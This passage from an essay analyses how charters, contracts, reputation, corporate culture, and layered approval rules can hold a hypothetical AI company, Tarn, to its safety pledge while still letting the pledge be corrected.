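Founders can also require an outside body's consent to some changes. When Reuters, the news agency, sold shares to the public in 1984, it gave a special share to a separate company whose trustees were to protect its independence. Reuters' rules prevented any shareholder from holding 15% or more. In 2008 the trustees allowed the Thomson family's holding company to exceed that limit, which made the merger with the Thomson Corporation possible. The trustees could waive the limit without leaving the decision to shareholders who stood to gain from the sale, but the limit also depended on their willingness to enforce it. Such a body can usually block changes but can't initiate them, and it depends on others for technical information unless the founders give it a right to inspect.

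### Charitable purposes that become impossible

Under the old charity law doctrine of *cy-près*, from the Norman French for "as near", a court can redirect charitable property to a similar purpose when the original one has become impossible, impracticable or unlawful. Traditionally, the court must also find that the donor had a general charitable aim beyond the specific project.

In *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867), a Massachusetts court dealt with a will that left money to build public opinion against slavery and to help people who had escaped it. The United States abolished slavery before the case ended, and the will did not say what should happen to the money then. The court worked out what the donor would have wanted and directed the money to the education of freed people and to poor Black residents of Boston, rather than returning it to the heirs.

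The doctrine helps much less when a purpose is still possible but another would do more good. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left shares worth around $10 million for charitable purposes in Marin County, one of the richest counties in California. The fund grew to several hundred million dollars after an oil company takeover. The foundation in charge asked a court to let it spend some of the money in poorer neighbouring counties, and in 1986 the court refused. The ruling protected the donor's choice from a trustee that preferred a different one, as founders who fear mission drift would want, but it also kept the money in Marin, where almost everyone involved could see that it would do less good.

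*Cy-près* applies to charitable property, so it could matter for a nonprofit that develops AI but not for an ordinary company like Tarn. Even for a nonprofit, a faulty test doesn't make the purpose it serves impossible, so a related doctrine, equitable deviation, fits better. It allows courts to change a charitable trust's methods when unforeseen circumstances would otherwise defeat its purpose, though a court case may take longer than developing several generations of models.

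### Making deals early or keeping options open

All these tools postpone decisions, but some agreements are possible only before the facts are known. For example, nobody will insure a house against lightning after lightning has struck it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes this argument about the period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

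Its main example has the United States and China each facing a 50% chance of winning complete dominance. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each country values resources by their logarithm, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much to it as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The gamble is then worth

0.5 × log₁₀(10,000) + 0.5 × log₁₀(1) = 2

A guaranteed 100 units would be worth the same, since log₁₀(100) is also 2. Each country would therefore accept any division that gave it more than 100 units, and the remaining 9,800 are the gain from a deal. If news gives either country a 90% chance of winning, the gain falls to 6,016, and at 99% it falls to 879. Whichever country the news favours, the odds become more lopsided. Forethought shows that in this model waiting never raises the expected gain, whatever the starting odds.

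The result depends on both sides agreeing on the odds, disliking risk and trusting the deal to hold. The last assumption is the weakest. A country that later becomes sure of winning has a strong reason to break the agreement, and if it controls nearly everything, a damaged reputation won't matter much to it. A reader of a shorter version, Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, objected that powerful parties have often broken deals. Forethought accepts that enforcement is difficult and suggests mutual monitoring, balanced growth and AI systems that would carry out the terms, but leaves open whether any of these would work.

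Winter and Bullock want governments to make binding decisions "under as little uncertainty as possible". They advise against strict limits on AI development for now, and equally against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, a proposal the US Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. Only 27 bills became law in 2023, so Congress probably would not have repealed a mistaken ban.

Winter and Bullock still want governments to impose some requirements immediately. AI companies would have to report to government and publish safety information, and there would be independent audits and protection for employees who disclose serious dangers. Governments would also hire experts and prepare if-then rules, which take effect only when a stated event occurs. Forethought would make the division of some future resources binding, along with the procedure for settling disputes. It would also limit the damage from a bad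 deal by capping what people can commit, perhaps at 10% of their future claims, or by giving agreements an expiry date. However, an expiry date may lead the parties to race for a stronger position before the next round of talks.

Forethought also proposes that a later arbiter could void a deal that one party had seriously misjudged given what was knowable at the time, but not merely because that party lost. Tarn needs almost the same distinction to tell whether a proposed change comes from learning or from temptation.

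The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest, because they involve different kinds of ignorance. Suppose Tarn and its main rival are considering an agreement that whichever of them first builds a dangerous model will pause and receive part of the other's revenue. If competition law allowed it, both might sign while neither knows who will lead. Once Tarn expects to be the one that pauses, its rival has little reason to agree to pay, so the bargain has to come early. Ignorance doesn't help anyone choose the number of networks in the hacking test, and engineers will choose a better number later. The early bargain could therefore fix who pays whom and leave a standing board to decide what counts as dangerous.

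Leaving decisions for later has a drawback that Winter and Bullock discuss only briefly. A government or company that waits until next year to choose its safeguards could choose strict ones or none, and by then the people deciding may be under more pressure. It is therefore reasonable to set Winter and Bullock's reporting and audit requirements early, because neither a later regulator nor a party to an early deal can act on a breach it can't see.

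### Who can enforce a term, and who interprets it

Contracts depend on a willing enforcer as much as charters and trusts do. Usually only the parties and outsiders they intended to benefit can sue. The parties can also release each other, and O'Keefe notes that the law usually protects their right to change a contract by mutual consent and usually doesn't let them give that right up. If Tarn made its pledge to the company that rents it computers, that company would probably agree to cancel the pledge as soon as Tarn asked, because it earns more when Tarn trains more. A safety charity would make a better counterparty, but it might suffer no financial loss from a breach and so recover little money. The founders would need to write in an effective remedy, such as an arbitrator's power to order a halt.

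A vague standard gives power to whoever interprets it. If the charter lets Tarn continue training when a model is "safe enough" and leaves that judgement to the board, the directors have nearly full discretion, whatever the founders intended. If a court decides, the judges have that power. If a panel decides, much depends on who appoints its members and whether the board can replace them after an unwelcome ruling.

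Outsiders with the right to sue also need to know that something has gone wrong. At Tarn, the engineers who ran a test would be the first to see that its result had been explained away. A statute can protect them from dismissal for reporting it, but it can't make them willing to report it.

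## How culture and reputation bind, and when they stop binding

The expectations of colleagues and managers largely determine whether an engineer at Tarn reports a breach, and whether the board cares depends on what Tarn would lose if outsiders found out. Economists have a theory that explains how such expectations can make people keep promises that no court would enforce, and predicts when those promises will fail.

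### A principle that outsiders can apply

No employment contract covers every situation, so the employer usually decides what happens in the ones it leaves out. Employees accept this if they expect fair treatment, and an employer who wants to keep hiring has a reason to treat them fairly. But the economist David Kreps noted that nobody makes specific promises about events they don't foresee, so when one happens, it's unclear how anyone could tell that the employer has broken a promise.

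His answer, in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (a chapter published in English in 1990), is that people judge the employer by a general principle they already know. Itoh (2016), in *A Retrospective*, quotes his definition of corporate culture as partly the principle and partly the means of communicating it. Subordinates need to know the principle so that they can monitor how their superiors apply it.

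Suppose Tarn's principle is "we don't run a model that we can't contain". The principle doesn't mention deceiving employees, but a new engineer or a journalist could see that it covers a model that tricks staff into revealing their passwords. Tarn's charter has no clause about such a model, so a court would have nothing to enforce, but Tarn could still lose trust by running it.

The principle has to be simple because the people applying it have little time and less information than the company. If it had twelve exceptions, Tarn could nearly always claim one, and outsiders couldn't tell an honest use from an excuse. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) asks how simple a good signal must be when what it conveys, such as how responsibly a company develops AI, is complicated. Rosenstock also argues that a statement of ethical intent signals nothing unless it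 reliably accompanies ethical conduct. Readers learn nothing from a statement that a careless company could publish just as easily.

A simple principle is also rigid. Tarn's engineers might want to spend one day running a model they can't fully contain, on machines with no network connection, to learn how a rival's similar model attacks. That could serve the founders' purpose better than refusing, but outsiders would see Tarn break its promise never to run such a model. Tarn must then either lose trust or give up a worthwhile experiment. The board can't remove this conflict with a vote, as it might if the obstacle were a charter clause.

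Kreps described his account as "far from inclusive" and thought economists still lacked a framework for dealing with the unforeseen. Gibbons, Grieder and colleagues (2021), in *Building an Equilibrium*, tested part of the idea in a laboratory with 121 pairs of buyers and sellers. Each pair had 15 minutes to chat and write a non-binding agreement. They knew the terms of the first five rounds and that the game would then change, but not how. After the change, the product was worth twice as much to the buyer, who in some rounds could also get an attractive deal elsewhere.

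Of the 60 pairs who received no further advice, 18 agreed on a general principle, usually with a price and quality for the opening rounds, while 41 agreed only on a price and quality. After the change, pairs with a principle earned 1,752 points on average, and those with only a price and quality earned 1,348. Pairs with a principle were more likely to do what they thought their agreement required in a new situation, but they weren't significantly more likely to agree with each other on what it required.

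These pairs chose their own agreements, so the ones that found a principle may have been better at cooperating anyway. The researchers therefore suggested that the other 61 pairs think about principles. The share with a principle rose to 85%, but average earnings hardly changed. At first, more sellers supplied the best quality, but some buyers paid less than the sellers expected, and quality then fell. Founders who tell their staff to adopt a principle may likewise find that staff repeat it without sharing an understanding of what it means. Tarn's staff might easily agree that the company should be safe and still disagree about who should bear the cost.

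### How much temptation a reputation can withstand

Even a clear principle needs a penalty for breaking it. Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, explain this with a game that Kreps used. One player decides whether to trust another. Without trust, both get 0. If the second player honours the trust, both get 1. If the second player betrays it, they get 2 and the first player loses 1. If they play only once, the second player does best by betraying, so the first should refuse to trust. If they play repeatedly, the first can trust until a betrayal and never again afterwards. Betrayal then gains the second player 1 in that round but loses them 1 in every later round.

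More generally, a company that cares only about its own payoffs keeps a promise if

g ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × v

Here g is the one-off gain from breaking the promise, v is the value per period of being trusted, and δ is the weight the company gives to the next period compared with this one. The fraction is the sum δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, so the right-hand side is the value today of all the trust the company would lose. If δ is 0.9 and v is 1, the company keeps its promise for any g up to 9.

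Now suppose the relationship also has a 40% chance of ending each period. The chance that it continues is 60%, so 0.9 in the formula becomes 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the limit falls to 0.54/0.46, or about 1.2. If outsiders notice only half of all breaches, the expected loss and the limit both halve.

| Largest temptation resisted (δ = 0.9, v = 1) | Outsiders notice every breach | Outsiders notice half of breaches |
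|---|---|---|
| Relationship never ends | 9 | 4.5 |
| 40% chance of ending each period | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Gibbons and Henderson count status, a feeling of belonging and the sense of making a difference as payoffs, along with money. Directors who would be ashamed to break the pledge gain less from breaking it, so culture can lead them to keep it when reputation alone would not.

The evidence they collect fits the condition fairly well. In an experiment by Dal Bó, people cooperated more when another round was more likely. In a study of 161 countries, Guriev and colleagues counted 98 nationalisations of foreign-owned oil assets between 1960 and 2006. Governments were more likely to seize the assets when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. So a government that respected foreign ownership while oil was cheap gave investors little evidence of what it would do when oil became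 expensive. Tarn's record of keeping its pledge while its models scored 20 has the same weakness.

Gibbons and Henderson also consider temptations that vary over time. Cooperation can then last for years and end at the first extreme temptation, even though nobody's character or plans have changed. The parties can sometimes prevent this by expecting less of each other when temptation is high. Price-fixing cartels, for example, may settle for lower prices in a boom, when undercutting the others would be most profitable. Tarn could similarly promise a full stop in ordinary times, but only external testing and a short delay when a rival is ahead. This promise would survive more pressure, but it would restrict Tarn least when the danger might be greatest.

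### A company that expects a decisive race

Suppose Tarn's directors think there is a 40% chance each year that some company will gain so large a lead that old reputations stop mattering. The limit on temptation then falls from 9 to about 1.2. The gain from breaking the pledge probably rises, because it now includes a better chance of winning. Being trusted would have to be worth nearly eight times as much per year to bring the limit back to 9.

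If, for example, governments began to decide which companies may train the most powerful models, being trusted would matter a great deal during the race itself. But it would matter less to a company that expected to be beyond any government's control within a year.

A known finishing date creates a further problem. In the last period, a company has no future trust to protect and breaks its promise if it gains by doing so. Everyone foresees this, so it has no trust to protect in the period before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, re-examined this kind of reasoning by adding a small amount of uncertainty about the players' payoffs. If outsiders think that Tarn's directors might keep the pledge whatever the consequences, even directors who would break it for enough gain have a reason to keep it,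 because a single breach would reveal that they are willing to break it. That reason weakens as the finish approaches, so reputation is likely to work better early in a race than near its end, when the models are probably more dangerous.

### How a culture lasts and how it changes

A public pledge affects who applies to work at Tarn, and people who chose the company for its pledge will tend to hire others like themselves. Promotion can strengthen or undo this selection. In the pharmaceutical companies that Gibbons and Henderson describe, managers wanted scientists to work almost like academics while helping to find drugs, and no formula could specify how many papers or conferences that required. Some companies tied promotion to a scientist's standing among outside scientists, and Henderson and Cockburn found that these companies produced more patents. Tarn could judge its safety researchers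 partly in the same way, so that they could advance without pleasing the board. However, Henderson and Cockburn didn't test whether this protects a mission.

Pay can work against a culture, because employees notice which behaviour an organisation rewards as well as what it tells them to do. Employees of Wells Fargo, an American bank, opened millions of accounts in customers' names without their consent. According to Stanford GSB's *David Kreps* (2017), the general view was that aggressive sales targets had driven them to it.

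Rapid growth makes the principle harder to pass on. Gibbons (2021), in *Deals That Start When You Sign Them*, calls the difficulty of reaching a shared understanding the "clarity problem". Experienced colleagues who understand one another well may still struggle to explain that understanding to newcomers, and may disagree about what it requires when circumstances change. Gibbons borrows an example from psychology, in which children see a cow, some grass and a chicken and must say which two belong together. Some pair the cow with the chicken because both are animals, and others with the grass because cows eat grass. Engineers at Tarn could disagree in the same way about whether a model that tricks people into revealing their passwords belongs with one that breaks into networks.

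Opinion within a company can also shift without anyone changing their mind. Suppose Tarn starts with 200 employees, of whom 80% would object if the board dropped the pledge. It then hires 600 people, of whom 30% would object. The objectors now number 160 + 180 = 340 out of 800, or about 43%, so the board no longer faces a majority against dropping the pledge.

Changing a culture on purpose is much harder. Gibbons cites a model in which people have to change how they classify situations before they can cooperate in a new way, and finds that this change can be slow, risky and dependent on the organisation's history. This difficulty would protect Tarn's pledge from a new chief executive who wanted to weaken it quietly, but it would also obstruct one who wanted engineers to take deception as seriously as network attacks.

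### Amoral drift and employees who own shares

In Kreps's theory, a reputation belongs to the company, so it can outlast any manager. An online set of research notes, *Kreps (1990)* (2010), explains how this can restrain people who will soon leave. An owner buys the company's name and can later sell it for the same price, but the name becomes worthless if he abuses it. A chief executive of Tarn who plans to sell her shares in three years has a similar reason to protect its good name. But this works only if the buyers value what the founders valued. If they would pay more for Tarn without its pledge, the chance to sell gives her a reason to drop the pledge.

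Hart and Zingales's "amoral drift" begins with such a buyer. Even shareholders who dislike the bid accept it, because each has little chance of deciding the outcome. Suppose a shareholder would gain $1,000 from the bid but would give up $50,000 to stop it if the decision were hers alone. If she has one chance in 10,000 of deciding the outcome, the damage counts for only $5 in her decision, so she sells. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that drift can also occur without a bidder, because many directors believe they have a legal duty to maximise share value.

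Hart and Zingales suggest protective charter terms, shares with unequal voting rights and boards like those of charitable foundations, which all take power from ordinary shareholders. The Harvard chapter replies that AI companies have already adopted such measures, and that they don't restrain the staff and suppliers who own equity, whom it calls "superstakeholders". Start-ups pay their staff partly in shares because they have little cash. An employee with only a salary usually wants a stable employer, but one with shares gains if a risky strategy succeeds. If it fails, a skilled AI developer can quickly find another job. In early 2024, OpenAI's staff were able to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

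The chapter shows that OpenAI's staff had a financial motive to revolt when the board dismissed the chief executive in November 2023, but not that this motive decided what they did. Loyalty to him or anger at a dismissal they didn't understand would also explain the revolt.

One remedy it considers is to give staff more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if accidents happen. But such grants typically pay out after about three years, while some dangers may take much longer to appear, and whoever measures safety would control a large part of staff pay. Another remedy is cheap debt that converts into shares if the company abandons its mission. The new shares would dilute existing shareholders' stakes and so reduce their gain from abandoning it, but a start-up may find few investors willing to lend on those terms.

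### When staff defend the mission

Employees who are hard to replace can also use their leverage to protect a mission. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, but it removed that exclusion in 2025. Many of these employees owned Google shares, but the contract was tiny compared with the company's revenue, so giving it up cost them almost nothing. Stopping Tarn's best model, by contrast, could cost its staff much of their wealth.

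Employees can punish a company by leaving, because it loses skills it needs and sometimes gains a competitor, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. But the threat is strongest before anyone leaves. If half of Tarn's 340 objectors resign when the board drops the pledge, the remaining 170 make up only 27% of the staff, and the board will meet less resistance next time. Those who resign may do more good at a rival that shares their principles, but they can no longer see Tarn's test logs.

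Dissent inside the company avoids that loss, but it depends on how managers respond. At Toyota, a worker who sees a problem can pull a cord that alerts a supervisor and may stop the assembly line. Gibbons and Henderson point out that workers and supervisors need a shared understanding of which problems justify pulling the cord and what happens to someone who pulls it by mistake. If Tarn's managers sideline the first engineer who halts a training run over a false alarm, the next one will probably wait for proof before halting a run.

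### Penalties only for those who pledge

The penalties for a breach discussed so far are lost trust and lost staff. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race for a large prize between two developers who can also agree to a direct penalty. Unsafe development costs less and is faster (1.5 times as fast in the main example), but it risks a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains.

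Suppose that risk is 60%, and ignore the small payments developers earn along the way. If two safe developers each get 1, two unsafe ones each get 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 on average. An unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize, worth 2 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 1.2 on average, and the safe one gets nothing. Each developer therefore does better by being unsafe, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both were safe.

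This conflict arises when the risk is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, developers in the model mostly choose safety anyway. Below it, they earn more as a group by taking the risk, so Han and colleagues treat a penalty for all unsafe work as over-regulation.

In their alternative, two developers can agree to be safe, and only one who breaks the agreement faces a penalty, which slows it down. The model has five strategies:

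- agree and keep the agreement, without punishing a cheat
- agree, keep the agreement and punish a cheat, at some cost in speed
- agree and then cheat
- refuse to agree and be unsafe
- refuse to agree but be safe anyway

Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 players who tend to copy whichever strategies earn more and occasionally try another. When players can make voluntary agreements, they mostly end up behaving in the way that is best for the group, whether the risk is low, medium or high. Agreements work at medium risk because players willing to agree act safely only with a partner who also agrees, so anyone who refuses faces an unsafe opponent and loses the benefit of a safe race. Results are similar if an outside institution punishes players who break an agreement. If punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survive, and Han and colleagues suggest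 damaging cheats' public reputations as another sanction.

Han and colleagues' model involves no real companies or people, and its players can always tell when a partner has cheated. The benefits also depend on both sides accepting an agreement. Tarn made its pledge alone, and its board faces a rival that has promised nothing. In the model, most players willing to agree would respond to such a rival by racing unsafely themselves.

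The model also leaves out harm to people outside the race. In a disaster, the unsafe developer loses its winnings but the public isn't hurt, so a 30% chance of disaster counts as a risk worth taking in the simulation. Including this harm would lower the level of risk above which safety is better for everyone, and would make leaving developers free to refuse an agreement look less attractive.

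## What combining the mechanisms adds, and what it costs

Tarn's founders wrote one pledge into the charter, published it and hired people who cared about it. All three mechanisms therefore held the company to the same pledge, including its faulty test. Fixing the test would require a shareholder vote, staff who treat the pledge as sacred might resist, and journalists might report the change as a broken promise. The founders could instead have split the pledge into parts and matched each part with a mechanism that changes at the right speed for it.

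### A separate procedure for each part of the pledge

Dixon and Landau (2018), in *Tiered Constitutional Design*, describe constitutions in which most provisions are fairly easy to amend but a few articles or principles have a more demanding procedure. A post on Balkinization (2022), a blog about constitutional law, favours such tiers but concedes to defenders of rigid rules that easy amendment can make politicians less willing to negotiate a compromise, since their opponents could soon undo it.

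Founders can sort the parts of a pledge by asking how soon each is likely to become wrong and how much a tempted successor would gain by changing it. The purpose will probably stay sound for decades, and a board that could rewrite it could escape the rest of the pledge. The figure of 50 networks may be out of date in two years. The choice of decision-maker needs as much protection as the purpose, because anyone who can replace the decision-makers can get whatever decision they like. When a case arises that nobody imagined, the people who meet it first have to use their own judgement.

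Tarn's original pledge was a single sentence about stopping training. Divided up, it might look like this:

| Part of the pledge | Where it goes | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: Tarn will not build models that it cannot keep from doing serious harm | Charter | Holders of 80% of the shares approve it in two votes a year apart, and an outside safety charity consents |
| Decision-makers: a panel of three, chosen by the charity, with access to all test logs and power to halt training | Charter | Same as for the purpose |
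| Disclosure: Tarn publishes every test result and every policy change, with reasons | Charter, and a contract with the charity | The board can add to it; cutting it back takes the same steps as changing the purpose |
| Test and limit: no more than 50 of 100 networks | Published safety policy | The board gives reasons and 60 days' notice, and the panel must agree; a stricter limit applies at once |
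| Unforeseen cases: "we don't run a model that we can't contain" | Culture | Nobody votes; staff discuss recent cases every year, and any engineer can take a dispute to the panel |

Suppose Tarn's best model scores 58, a rival is ahead, and the board wants to raise the limit to 60. It has to publish its reasons, keep training paused for 60 days and persuade three people who own no shares. To abolish the panel, it needs the charity's consent and at least a year.

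The engineers with the broken test have an easier time. They show the panel that old weaknesses inflate the score, and the board proposes a new test that includes deceiving employees. Two months later, training can resume on the model that scored 58. Training stops on the model that scored 40 as soon as the panel confirms that the new test is stricter for it. This happens without a shareholder vote or a change to the purpose.

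The founders' original pledge covered only hacking, while their new purpose clause covers any serious harm, so it will still apply if the worst danger turns out to be something else. But the broader wording gives the panel much more to interpret, and its three members may interpret it badly and will be hard to remove.

### How the layers support one another

In the reputation example, Tarn could resist only half as much temptation if outsiders missed half of all breaches. A duty to publish test results could therefore double the temptation Tarn can resist, without making anyone there more honest. The duty is also easy to enforce, because a judge can tell whether Tarn published a score by the due date, though perhaps not whether a model is safe enough.

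*Braiding* (Gilson, Sabel and Scott, 2010) argues that research on contracts has paid too little attention to terms that make the parties share information. That research concentrates on terms that give the parties incentives to act in particular ways, and it assumes that informal enforcement depends on existing trust. The collaborating companies discussed in *Braiding* use formal terms largely to share information, and trust can grow out of what each side learns. A founder could copy this fairly easily, since a duty to share information doesn't need updating each time the technology changes.

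Whistleblower protection connects culture to the law. An engineer who cares about the pledge may see that a manager has explained away a result, but she can do little if that manager is the only person she can tell. If she has the right to go to the panel and is protected from dismissal, the panel can use what she knows to make a decision that is binding under the charter.

Public promises shape the culture through hiring. The charter also helps shape it, because a newcomer can read the purpose there even if no colleague remembers why the founders wrote it.

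People may also defend a rule more firmly if they expect others to back them. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher, describes guards at some American nuclear power plants who said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. He argues in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) that a larger force might make each guard more willing to fight. Similarly, an engineer at Tarn is more likely to object if she expects the panel to support her.

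Some evidence from business suggests that formal and informal governance go together. Poppo and Zenger (2002), in *Do formal contracts and relational governance function as substitutes or complements?*, found that among companies buying information services, managers with more customised contracts also relied more on the working relationship, and the combination went with better results. But careful managers might simply be good at both. The finding also may not carry over to an organisation protecting its mission, because a supplier of information services has a customer who will complain if it fails.

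### When a good contract destroys trust

A legal term can also weaken an informal promise. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) models a company that pays a worker two bonuses. The company owes the first under a contract if the worker reaches a target that a court can check, such as a number of items produced. It only promises the second, for contributions that it and the worker can both see but couldn't prove to a court. The target is imperfect because on some days hard work doesn't raise the count, and on others a little work raises it a lot.

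The company keeps its promise about the second bonus if

V(both) − V(after) ≥ r × b

Here V(both) is the company's expected profit per period while the worker trusts it, V(after) is its profit per period after it breaks its word, r is the interest rate per period and b is the promised bonus. After a breach, the worker never believes such a promise again but may still accept a contract based on the target. If such a contract would lose money, the company closes and V(after) is zero.

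A better target raises V(both). If the contract is profitable by itself, the better target raises V(after) by even more, so the company has less to lose by breaking its promise. If the contract is unprofitable by itself, V(after) stays at zero, so the company has more to lose.

In a 1993 working-paper version, Baker and colleagues give an example with an interest rate of 9% in which no promise can survive without a contract. Their equations, applied to a fairly good target and a poor one (a distortion of 1 and of 4 on their scale), give these profits:

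| | Contract alone | Promise alone | Both available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good target | 0.022 | Not credible | 0.022, because the company would break the promise |
| Poor target | −0.003, so the company closes | Not credible | 0.050 |

The company earns more than twice as much with the worse target. With that target, neither the contract nor the promise works alone, but the contract adds just enough profit to make the relationship worth protecting, and most of the effect then comes from the promise. The highest profit any arrangement could reach is 0.063.

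For Tarn, V(after) is what the company could still earn once researchers and customers had stopped believing its pledge. If a law sets a minimum safety standard and most customers are content with a certificate that Tarn meets it, Tarn loses little by dropping a stricter voluntary promise. A law that only requires Tarn to publish its test results doesn't protect its income in this way, because a company with bad results and no credibility would still lose its customers. A legal minimum may be worth more than the promise it displaces if it prevents the worst harm itself, so this isn't a reason to keep safety laws weak, but founders shouldn't count on having both the law and the promise.

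Two company cases in the working paper are consistent with the model, though neither tests it. Lincoln Electric, which makes welding equipment, paid workers about half their pay by the piece and the rest as a bonus that depended on their supervisors' judgement. The bonuses came to roughly twice the company's net income, so it had a strong reason to cut them. Baker and colleagues suggest the piece rate made the workers so productive that the company wanted to keep their trust. IBM's promise of lifetime employment failed in the early 1990s as the company's prospects worsened, which fits the model because a less profitable future makes trust worth less.

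The model does not account for people resenting a contract. Real employees might, and an engineer who used to report any odd behaviour that worried her may report only the items listed on a form once one is introduced. Experiments have looked at how often control crowds out goodwill in this way. The risk is probably greatest where the law regulates behaviour that goodwill already supports, which is another reason to keep detailed legal rules out of the area that Tarn leaves to its culture.

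### When everybody assumes that somebody else is watching

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the sites less secure. Donald Norman explains Sagan's three reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). One event can disable all the protections at once, as when an accident to a DC-10 airliner cut all three of its hydraulic lines because they ran through the same part of the fuselage. People check less carefully when they know others are checking. People also take more risks when they feel better protected.

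Norman's example of the second problem is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had reviewed before it crashed in 2004, apparently because switches were installed upside down. He suspects the number of reviewers contributed to the crash, but he has no evidence of how carefully each one looked. At Tarn, the panel might skim a test report because the engineers have signed it, and the engineers might check it less carefully before signing because the panel will read it. The board might approve a riskier training run because it is relying on both.

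Norman adds that if a safeguard gets in the way of work, the most dedicated workers will find a way round it, for example by propping open a locked door. If the panel takes six weeks to review every large training run, Tarn's engineers may start dividing large runs into small ones.

Whether another safeguard helps depends on how much it weakens the others. In Sagan's example of shirking, as Bunn describes it, one guard is 75% effective and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. If the guards' failures are otherwise independent, two guards together are 84% effective and three are 83%, so adding the third slightly reduces protection. With six, each guard's effectiveness falls to zero. Bunn instead assumes that each new guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level. Two guards are then 87% effective and three are 90%.

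Bunn found no public data showing which version is closer to the truth. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but a simulation also depends on what its designer assumes about the guards. Bunn suggests using mock attacks to find out, and a company could do something similar. For example, Tarn's panel could occasionally have someone plant an error in a test report and record who catches it.

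### What joint vetoes cost

Safety engineers call the use of several protections "defence in depth". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends it for general-purpose AI and compares it to fighting infection with vaccines, masks and hand-washing together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows that the benefit depends heavily on the protections failing for different reasons. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time, independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, the combined failure rate is still 10%, so nine of them add nothing.

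The numbers for Tarn below are illustrative. Suppose a change to the safety policy needs approval from the shareholders, the panel and the staff. Each group mistakenly approves 30% of harmful changes and mistakenly rejects 30% of good ones, and the mistakes are independent. A harmful change then passes with probability

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%

But a good change also needs all three approvals, which it gets with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, so 66% of good changes fail.

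Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, give a general formula for a committee of n members that needs k approvals. If each member approves with probability p, the committee approves with probability

Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. For two approvals out of three, a harmful change passes with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or about 22%. By the same sum, the committee blocks 22% of good changes.

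The groups' mistakes at Tarn probably aren't independent. A rival's release could make the shareholders fear for their money, the staff fear for their shares and the panel fear that stopping is pointless. Suppose such common shocks lead all three groups to approve any harmful change 20% of the time, and that otherwise each errs independently with probability 0.125, which keeps each group's overall error rate at 30%. All three then approve a harmful change with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or about 20%.

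| Approvals needed | Harmful changes that pass, independent mistakes | Harmful changes that pass, with the common shock | Good changes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group decides alone | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| All three groups | 2.7% | 20% | 66% |
| Two of the three | 22% | 23% | 22% |

If mistakes about good changes stay independent, as assumed in the last column, the common shock removes most of the joint veto's benefit, but the veto still blocks as many good changes. Compared with a two-of-three rule, it stops only about 3 more harmful changes in every 100, while blocking 44 more good ones.

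If harmful and good proposals are equally common and mistakes are independent, the joint veto does better than the two-of-three rule when adopting a harmful change does more than about 2.3 times as much damage as blocking a good one. With the common shock, that threshold rises to about 13 times. Abolishing the panel might well be that harmful, but moving the limit from 50 networks to 55 probably isn't. The charter should therefore reserve joint vetoes for the few changes that could do irreversible damage.

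Joint vetoes over every decision reduce drift but increase lock-in. Founders can avoid much of this trade-off by letting each group decide the subjects it understands best. Suppose the panel reads the test logs and so makes each kind of mistake about tests only 15% of the time, while the other two groups still make each kind 30% of the time. A two-of-three vote would also err about 15% of the time, so the panel alone would decide about as accurately, and faster.

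The layers also need different weak points. With the common shock, any two of Tarn's groups both approve a harmful change about 21% of the time, and requiring the third group's approval only reduces that to 20%. Replacing the third group with an outside regulator who misses half of all harmful changes, but for reasons unrelated to Tarn's share price, reduces it to 11%. Dung and Mai draw the same conclusion about safety research, where a less reliable technique is often worth more if it fails in different conditions. They list unwillingness to pay for safety as a shared weakness, and it would affect most of Tarn's layers at once. A panel with fixed pay from an endowment is therefore a better guard against a frightened board than a panel with shares in Tarn, even if the second panel knows more about AI.

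### Does layering only disguise who decides?

A sceptic could say that somebody at Tarn still has the last word and that the founders have only made that person harder to find. Joint vetoes do make it harder to tell who decided. Sah and Stiglitz observe that the more important a decision is, the more people have to approve it and the less any one of them matters, which they suggest may explain why even senior people feel powerless. The committee members they describe all want the same thing and differ only in judgement, but Tarn's groups want different things, so each can also blame the others for a decision it welcomed.

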